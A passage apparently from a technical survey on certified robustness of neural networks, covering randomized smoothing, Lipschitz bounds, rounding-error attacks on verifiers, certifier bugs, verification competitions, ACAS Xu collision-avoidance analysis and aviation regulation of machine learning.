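The choice of σ remains a compromise, because small noise cannot certify large radii and large noise makes predictions less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level depend on the image. Because an attacker might change the input so that the system picks another σ, the method uses a second smoothed network to choose σ and certifies that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error add up. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean.

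The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The 2019 figures and those from Lei and Hedayatnia and their colleagues use the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 67 | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser, σ chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
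| One network, no denoiser (Lei and colleagues) | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on misleading noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 images. Their result at radius 1 is 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 73%. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images and got 51.2%, with an interval of 47% to 56%. The three recent papers are also hard to compare because they use different classifiers. The plain denoising method, which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2022, scores 54%, 52.4% and 41.4% at radius 1 in these papers, and the scores differ largely because of the classifier.

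On ImageNet, choosing σ per image did slightly worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, but it still certified some images at radius 2, which is beyond the largest radius that σ = 0.5 can certify.

### Smoothing as a Lipschitz limit

Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks rest on the same principle. Let p_c(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that receive class c. Whatever the original network is like, the function

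$$G_c(x) = \Phi^{-1}\big(p_c(x)\big)$$

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Moving the input by a distance r therefore lowers the winner's value by at most r/σ and raises a rival's by at most r/σ. The two can meet only if 2r/σ is at least the gap between them, and solving for r gives Cohen and colleagues' radius exactly.

A smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz bound, which the engineer sets by choosing the noise level σ. The original network can be arbitrarily steep, because averaging over the noise flattens it. But nobody can write down the averaged function, so the program must estimate it separately for each input.

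### Smoothing for regression

Cullen and colleagues observe that most certification work concerns classifiers and that extensions to regression are recent. The Lipschitz property of smoothing applies to both classification and regression, because it holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1.

Averaging a regression network's outputs over noise gives a guarantee, but often a loose one. Suppose a network estimates distances between 0 and 100 metres, its average output under noise with σ = 0.5 is 20 metres, and the input may move by up to 0.1. Rescaling the outputs to between 0 and 1 and applying the property shows only that the average stays between 14.9 and 26.1 metres. The range is this wide because it must also hold for a network whose noisy outputs are all either 0 or 100.

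The median usually does better. For any threshold t, the share of noisy outputs at or below t is the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1, so the property limits how fast that share can change. Applying this at every threshold gives

$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; \mathrm{median}(x') \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where q_p(x) is the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs at x falls. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the limits are the 42.1st and 57.9th percentiles. If these are 19.7 and 20.4 metres and the median is 20, an attacker cannot move the median by more than 0.4 metres, even if a few noisy copies give absurd answers.

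A program estimates the percentiles by sorting a sample of outputs, then sets the lower limit slightly lower and the upper limit slightly higher to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 outputs, the upper limit would be roughly the 5,960th smallest instead of the 5,793rd.

The guarantee depends on how the outputs spread. If half the noisy copies give about 20 metres and half about 60, one percentile is about 20 metres and the other about 60, so the guarantee allows a change of about 40 metres. The engineer therefore checks the tolerance at each input, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded regression network has the same tolerance everywhere. Zhang and Frank's 2026 method, described earlier, keeps the average instead of the median.

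### Cost, certainty and accuracy

The two designs differ most clearly on ImageNet at radius 1. The smoothing column uses the fixed-noise system that Sun and colleagues tested.

| | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Denoiser with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the network per certificate | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Chance of a false certificate | None, if L is correct | At most 0.1% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 41.0% | 74.4% |
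| Certified accuracy | 22.4% | 52.4% |

Smoothing is far more accurate here. The same system certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5, which is more than LipNeXt classifies correctly, certified or not, when trained for the much smaller radius of 36/255. Both methods still lose a good deal of accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT-large, a classifier of the kind Sun and colleagues used, is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. Noise with σ = 0.5 lowers this by about 14 points, and σ = 1 lowers it to 56.0%. This loss again weakens the second premise of the safety argument, since LipNeXt trained for radius 1 misclassifies 59% of ordinary images.

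On CIFAR-10 the difference nearly disappears. The best smoothing result that Hedayatnia and colleagues list at radius 0.25 is 74.9%. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28, and its ordinary accuracy of 92.7% is well above that of the smoothed networks. Lipschitz limits can therefore work well on small images when there is plenty of training data. It is unknown whether more data and larger networks would make them work well on ImageNet too.

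The computing time that smoothing requires affects research as well as use. Lei and colleagues' best network took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. At that rate, the 50,000 images of the usual validation set would take one processor 58 days, which explains why tests use 500 images or fewer. A smaller version with 10,000 copies took 6 seconds and still certified 45.2% at radius 1, while one older denoising method needed 52 minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that replacing much of the sampling with a formula makes certification nearly ten times faster. The formula relies on a linear approximation of the network near the input, which adds a source of error that plain sampling does not have.

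Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies of the input. It takes fewer extra copies than this suggests. With 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The time each certificate takes is a more serious obstacle for a system that must respond quickly.

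Guaranteeing the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, which neither design can practically reach. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing would need σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. A better network would not solve the problem, because the goldfinch and pineapple photographs described earlier are only 19 apart in ℓ2 distance. Balls of radius 12.2 around them overlap, so no classifier that tells the two apart could certify both at that radius.

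## When the proof does not hold for the running program

The certificates described so far rest on theorems about real numbers, which can have unlimited digits, but computers keep only a limited number and round the result of almost every step. The fifth premise of the safety argument is that the proof also holds for the running program. This premise fails if rounding changes the network's answer or if the program that issues the certificates contains a mistake.

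### A margin lost to rounding

Suppose a device runs the small network from earlier sections but keeps only three significant digits of each result. The network assigns class B to the reference input (0.804, 0.505), and each of the input's two numbers may change by up to 0.1. In exact arithmetic, B's lead is smallest at (0.904, 0.405), where B scores 1.810 and A scores 1.808. A verifier can therefore prove that the class is B for every allowed input.

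At that point the device rounds the sum of the inputs from 1.309 to 1.31. It then calculates 1.809 for A and 1.811 for B, and rounds both to 1.81. Standard software breaks a tie by choosing the first class, so the device answers A. The proof therefore does not hold for the device, although it is correct for the formula.

Single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, carry about seven significant digits, so each rounding error is small. But a large network adds up millions of rounded products, and the total depends on the order of the additions. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, while adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010. Two chips that add in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same weights and input.

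### Attacks that use rounding error

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. Then they used the verifier to find a permitted change to the image that almost altered its classification, and made tiny random adjustments to that change, looking for one where rounding error altered the classification. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified input inside a set that the verifier had certified as robust. One implementation, which gives up some numerical accuracy for speed, accounted for 32 of the 82.

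The darkened images were not in the test set, so the attack did not break the certificate of any unaltered test image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) broke the certificates of unaltered test images by finding adversarial examples within their certified radius.

Looser bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, where the margin was too small. Jia and Rinard could still defeat CROWN by designing a network with a unit that never switches on in exact arithmetic but does after rounding. They also reject the simple remedy of proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because someone who controls the weights can make the effect of rounding larger than any such allowance.

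### Three flaws in a certifier

A mistake in the certifying program can do far more damage than rounding in the network. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program that Leino and colleagues wrote for their abstaining networks. The program derives each radius from a Lipschitz bound. They took an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel, so the network was no more robust than before. But the program calculated a much too small Lipschitz constant, so it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The network that Leino and colleagues had trained for this radius had a certified accuracy of 62.8%.

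Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. They traced the error to a small number added to prevent division by zero. To measure how much a layer stretches its input, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and divides the result by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The added number makes no difference for weights of ordinary size, but when the weights are tiny, it is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks in every round and the estimate is too low.

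The second flaw was that the program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies on a decision boundary and has a true radius of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for all three classifiers they tried. The third flaw was a rounding error. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every output at every radius.

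These flaws matter most when a stranger supplies the network or the inputs. For example, a company might download a classifier, run the certifier on it and trust a false result. There is little sign that the flaws distort results for normally trained networks. On three such networks, Tobler and colleagues' certifier gave certified accuracies within 0.22 percentage points of the older program's.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant from above

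The repeated multiplication, called power iteration, can produce false certificates even without the bug. It measures how much a layer stretches one particular vector, which is never more than the layer's Lipschitz constant, so the estimate is either exact or too low. The radius is the margin divided by L√2, so an estimate that is too low gives a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues therefore use Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above.

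Take a layer that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, so that its true constant is 2.

| Rounds | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration at 1.581 would make the radius 26% too large. Starting from (0, 1) would keep the estimate at 1 however many rounds the program ran, making the radius twice its true size.

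Gram iteration multiplies a weight matrix by its transpose, then repeats this with the result. The square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries is never smaller than the most that matrix can stretch a vector. Taking further square roots undoes the repeated multiplication and gives an upper bound on the stretch of the original matrix. Stopping early overestimates the stretch, so the certified radius is too small but still valid.

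Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematical proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Where it shortens a number to 16 decimal places, it adds an upper bound on the error, and its square-root routine always returns a value at or above the true root.

| Images | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Time to bound the constants | Certified accuracy |
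|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% |
| Clothing | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% |

The program bounds the constants once per network, after which each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. The greater limitation is that it handles only simple networks, with fully connected layers, ReLUs and no bias terms. Leino and colleagues' more flexible CIFAR-10 network certified 58.4% of images at almost the same radius.

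The Dafny proof covers the certifier's code but assumes the network uses exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its results. A certificate could therefore still fail in the same way as on the three-digit device.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Most verifiers' code has not been proven correct, so researchers test it. This is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to most hard verification problems. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem on a set of vision transformers, and no other program found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

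Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a collection of networks with planted adversarial inputs, so some of the correct verification results are known in advance. They trained each network to misclassify its planted inputs by only a small margin, because a larger margin made the inputs easier for attacks to find. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version evidently includes some true properties too, since five programs each proved 14 of its 60 problems without contradiction.

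SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, encodes logical formulas as networks, much like the construction used earlier to explain NP-completeness. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution and half have none, so it can reveal both false proofs and false counterexamples.

### Deciding whether a counterexample is real

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the limits by no more than a small tolerance. If the limit was 0.1, a change of slightly more than 0.1 could count as a counterexample to a property that another program had correctly proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a stricter rule, under which the input must satisfy the limits exactly and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software.

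If the resulting output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts as correct and takes precedence over any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise other programs for claiming a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the result in borderline cases may depend on the software they chose.

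Eight of the 13 programs gave answers that the organisers penalised in the main track.

| Program | Penalised answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The published penalty counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Only a false proof would lead someone to trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributes its penalties to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, an error that does not make a network look safe. The known-answer benchmarks revealed errors in several programs. SoundnessBench accounts for eight of NeuralSAT's penalties and the only one given to α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark. SAT ReLU accounts for all 14 of SuperSimple's penalties and CORA's only one.

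A claimed proof counts as correct unless somebody produces a counterexample, so a clean record is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the organisers still credited it with 204 proved properties.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

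A verifier can allow for rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. On the three-digit device, the sum of the inputs at (0.904, 0.405) then lies between 1.30 and 1.31. A's score is at most 1.81 and B's is at least 1.80, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown". PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

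Outward rounding makes the bounds somewhat less precise, and the proof holds only for the implementations that the analysis accounted for. Jia and Rinard note that using a faster convolution routine or a chip that computes with fewer digits may invalidate it. They want developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

Exact arithmetic would remove rounding from the verifier, but the proof would apply only to a network that also uses exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported this, and they expected exact solvers to be too slow.

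Another option is to restrict the network's values to a coarse grid. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and no implementation is wrong by as much as 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple always recovers the correct result, so the verifier and the device agree exactly. The drawback is that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

Adapting a network for encryption can change it much more than rounding does. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes servers that run networks on encrypted data without decrypting it. The encryption supports little beyond addition and multiplication, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial that resembles it only over a limited range. A legitimate input can push a value outside that range and make the result impossible to decrypt. Testing on sample inputs may miss this, so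 Manino and his collaborators first calculate ranges that the values are guaranteed to stay within, then fit the polynomials to those ranges.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also record its proof so that a simpler program can check it. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the record would list the two cases and the formula that bounds A's score in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, without repeating the verifier's search.

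With such a record, a bug in the verifier no longer matters, as long as the checker is correct. But the record grows with the number of cases, and a hard problem may need a million cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. The competition's organisers aim to require these records for every claimed proof in the longer term.

A small checker is also easier to verify than a full verifier. Tobler and colleagues estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it, so they chose a short certification routine.

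### Certificates for a hidden network

All these checks need access to the weights, which companies often keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an outsider that a calculation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. The company first commits to its weights, typically by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and then proves that a certification method succeeds on those weights.

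The cryptography uses whole numbers from a limited range, so the calculation loses even more precision than in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Baluta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols overlooked this loss and could therefore certify something false. Their system carries intervals through the network in a way that stays sound despite the rounding. It produces proofs up to about 100 times faster than the best earlier protocol for certifying fairness, and they describe it as the first to certify robustness in zero knowledge.

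Intervals give loose bounds, so the system may fail to certify many networks that are robust. A valid proof also covers only the weights the company committed to, so the outsider still needs evidence that the company is running that network.

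## From a guaranteed network to a safe aircraft or controller

Even a sound proof about the right program covers only the network's outputs. The sixth premise of the safety argument is that outputs within the tolerance keep the whole system safe. Engineers have the best chance of showing this for small networks whose inputs are physical quantities. Such a network may have only five inputs, each with a known unit and range, and its output moves a machine whose motion engineers can describe with equations.

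### Ten requirements for a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues took their example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn either way at 3 degrees a second. Its early prototype uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time left before the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

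Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks. The third says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". In numbers, the input set is

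$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad |\theta| \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

The distance ρ is in feet, and the speeds are in feet per second. The direction θ is in radians, so the intruder lies within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Its heading relative to the drone's, ψ, would be 3.14 if they flew in exactly opposite directions. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score.

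The table gives the results from 2017. The hours are the total computing time for the questions that the program settled.

| Requirement | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
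| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
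| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The program settled 166 of the 171 questions in about ten days of computing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* applied the first four requirements to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three programs settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

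Sometimes a counterexample shows that the requirement is wrong, not the network. The second requirement failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was too strict. The counterexample to the eighth requirement, the disagreement with the original table mentioned earlier, was a real fault. Simulations had also shown it, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

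### Requirements for a region of states

Each of these requirements covers a region of states, with no reference input, and lists the advice that is acceptable there. The seventh requirement covers every distance, direction and speed for which the network was designed. Someone has to know which advice is acceptable throughout the region, and in the case of aircraft, engineers often do.

An ordinary robustness guarantee can be too strict for this task. When an intruder is dead ahead, a left turn and a right turn may both be safe, and a tiny change in the intruder's direction may switch the advice from one to the other. The network is then not robust at that point, although it meets the third requirement. The guarantee can also be too weak, because a network that answered "clear of conflict" throughout the region would be perfectly robust but break the requirement everywhere.

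Katz and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness around five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one network. For one input, the program proved that the advice was stable for changes of up to 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. For another, it proved stability at 0.01 in six seconds and at 0.1 in four hours. They expected robustness to vary between inputs and concluded that engineers would need to set a separate acceptable limit for each one.

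### Predicting how long a part will last

The sixth premise is easiest to check when someone uses a network's output only once, to make a decision. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed such an example to the competition. Its three regression networks take 400 to 800 values, such as successive sensor readings, and estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part. With a good estimate, an airline can replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule.

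The benchmark has three types of requirement. The robustness requirements change between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40% and limit how far the estimate may move. Others require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The third type is monotonicity, which means that the estimate may move in only one direction as certain inputs change. For a reading that rises with wear, such as vibration, a natural version is

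$$x' \text{ shows more wear than } x \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \le f(x)$$

Seven programs settled all 62 problems, proving the requirement in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. The published totals combine the three types.

Monotonicity matters because overestimating a part's life is more dangerous than underestimating it. A guarantee that the estimate stays within 10 hours of its original value would still let it rise from 100 hours to 108 as the part wears, which monotonicity rules out. But neither condition guarantees that the estimate is accurate.

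Suppose an airline replaces a part as soon as its estimated remaining life falls below 30 hours, and no flight lasts longer than 8. Suppose the estimate is at most 12 hours too high when the sensors are accurate, and sensor noise can raise it by at most 10 hours more. A part that passes the check has at least 30 − 12 − 10 = 8 hours left, just enough for the longest flight. A robustness guarantee can establish the 10-hour limit. The 12-hour limit would normally come from tests on recorded data, so the conclusion is only as reliable as those tests.

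### Errors that build up in a loop

A controller's output affects its next input. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, therefore distinguishes static properties, which concern one run of the network, from properties of the feedback loop, which concern a sequence of states. Tools that verify static properties generally cannot verify a loop without further reasoning about how the controlled system changes over time.

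Suppose a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane grows by 10% at every step if nobody corrects it. The ideal controller subtracts 30% of the current distance, which leaves 80%. If the network's correction is never more than 0.1 metres from the ideal one, the distance d obeys

$$d_{t+1} \le 0.8\,d_t + 0.1$$

A vehicle that starts in the centre can be at most 0.1 metres away after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three. The distance never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5 metres. If the controller makes the same errors but does not correct for the vehicle's position, the limit becomes

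$$d_{t+1} \le 1.1\,d_t + 0.1$$

| Steps | Largest distance with factor 0.8 (metres) | Largest distance with factor 1.1 (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 116 |

The error at each step is the same in both columns, but whether it builds up depends on the factor, which the vehicle and the controller together determine. If the vehicle has 1 metre of room, a factor of 0.8 allows errors of up to 0.2 metres per step indefinitely. With a factor of 1.1, no error limit above zero can guarantee that the vehicle stays in its lane forever, and guaranteeing it for even 20 steps would require errors below 1.8 centimetres.

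A robustness guarantee cannot show that the controller corrects enough. A network that gives the same steering command for every input is perfectly robust, but it leaves the factor at 1.1.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

Meeting the third ACAS Xu requirement is little evidence that the drone will avoid a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, then whatever the network advises, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Preventing the collision depends on advice given much earlier.

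Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They generously assumed perfect sensors, drones that follow advice instantly, and intruders that fly straight at constant speed. Their program starts from all possible near mid-air collisions, divided into 1,267,200 groups of states. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. It repeats this second by second. If it gets back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision. If every path ends before reaching such a state, no collision is possible.

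The program rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, so that the number of cases is finite. The proof therefore applies to a version of the system that does the same rounding.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, a slow drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not avoid it, which suggests that the system needs a longer range. In another, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path.

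In a third case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −3.14 to 3.14 radians. Both values represent "directly behind", but as inputs they are 6.28 apart. A small norm ball around one does not contain the other, so a robustness guarantee would not have covered this jump, even though the aircraft had hardly moved.

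Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. In encounters at constant altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million simulations.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, against intruders of any speed the system was designed for. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the result is of little use for most drones, and at 964 feet per second the original system could still allow a collision. The networks belong to an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu, but they show that networks can meet most of a sensible list of requirements and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

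### Reachable sets and certificates for a loop

Engineers can also calculate forwards with reachable-set analysis, which encloses all the states the system could be in after one step, then all the states it could reach from there, and so on. If the vehicle in the lane example starts within 0.2 metres of the centre, it is within 0.26 metres after one step and 0.308 after two. For a real network, each enclosure is somewhat too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the enclosure can grow past the safety limit even if the system never crosses it. Fink and colleagues note that most methods of this kind cover only a fixed number of steps.

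Checking a single step can be enough to certify a system for unlimited time. In the lane example, a vehicle within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres after the next step, so it is still within 1 metre, and the same argument applies to every later step. A function that defines a safe region in this way is called a barrier function. A Lyapunov function instead shows that the system approaches its goal, because its value falls at every step until the system gets there. The distance d from the centre is a Lyapunov function here, since 0.8d + 0.1 is smaller than d whenever d is above 0.5.

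For a complicated system, engineers can train a second network as the certificate. They join the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one network, and an ordinary verifier checks the one-step condition over the whole region. The 2026 competition included two benchmarks of this kind. One draws on nine control tasks with two to six state variables and requires the certificate to hold over the entire bounded state space. Three programs settled all 12 of its problems, half of them with counterexamples. The other concerns a controller for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in two dimensions. Two programs settled all 80 of its problems, proving 68.

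The networks in these benchmarks have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters. Fink and colleagues say that constructing valid certificates for large networks is still an open problem.

The proof also depends on the equations of motion. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the real equations with a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof is about the approximation. A modest error in the model can make the guarantee fail for the real vehicle. In the lane example, if wind the model omits pushes the vehicle another 0.15 metres at each step, the largest distance rises from 0.5 metres to 1.25, which is outside the lane.

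### Safety nets and safety cases

Another way to make a network dependable is to store its mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center study this approach using simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. They run the network at every point of the grid on which the original table is defined and record each point where the two disagree in a much smaller table, called a safety net. In use, the system first looks for the current state in the safety net and runs the network only if the state isn't there.

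Their best networks matched at least 97% of the original data. Including the safety net, the system for horizontal turns was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table, and the one for climbing and descending was more than ten times smaller. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and real aircraft are usually between them. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu used verifiers to check 304,000 boxes that included the space between the points, but only for aircraft flying at the same altitude and at fixed speeds.

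Christensen and colleagues describe the outputs as 100% correct, meaning that they match the original table. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the new system will give the same advice. To call the aircraft safe, engineers need a safety case, a structured argument that supports this claim with evidence. For a collision-avoidance system, they would have to argue that following the table prevents collisions in the expected encounters, that the network and its safety net reproduce the table, that the sensors are accurate enough, that the hardware runs the program correctly and that the aircraft can turn as advised. A proof about the network supports the second of these claims.

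Researchers have set out a safety case for the ACAS Xu version that includes formal verification results as evidence. Christensen and colleagues also cite a review of certification methods for machine learning, which concluded that no single method is enough at every level of risk. Formal verification, monitoring during use and limits built into the design each meet only some of the objectives.

### What regulators and standards require

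The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in a series of concept papers. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA asks for evidence that a model is stable and robust across all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones, and that statistical testing alone cannot provide such evidence. They do not say that EASA requires a formal proof. They describe their system's exact agreement with the table as an EASA requirement in one place and as more than EASA requires in another.

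In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects but does not mention formal proof. The agency did publish a report with Collins Aerospace in 2023 on using formal methods to assess trained models.

EASA's guidance is also becoming regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

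Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It does not specify how a company must demonstrate this. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For aircraft, the requirements take effect mainly through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

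The aviation industry is preparing its own standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

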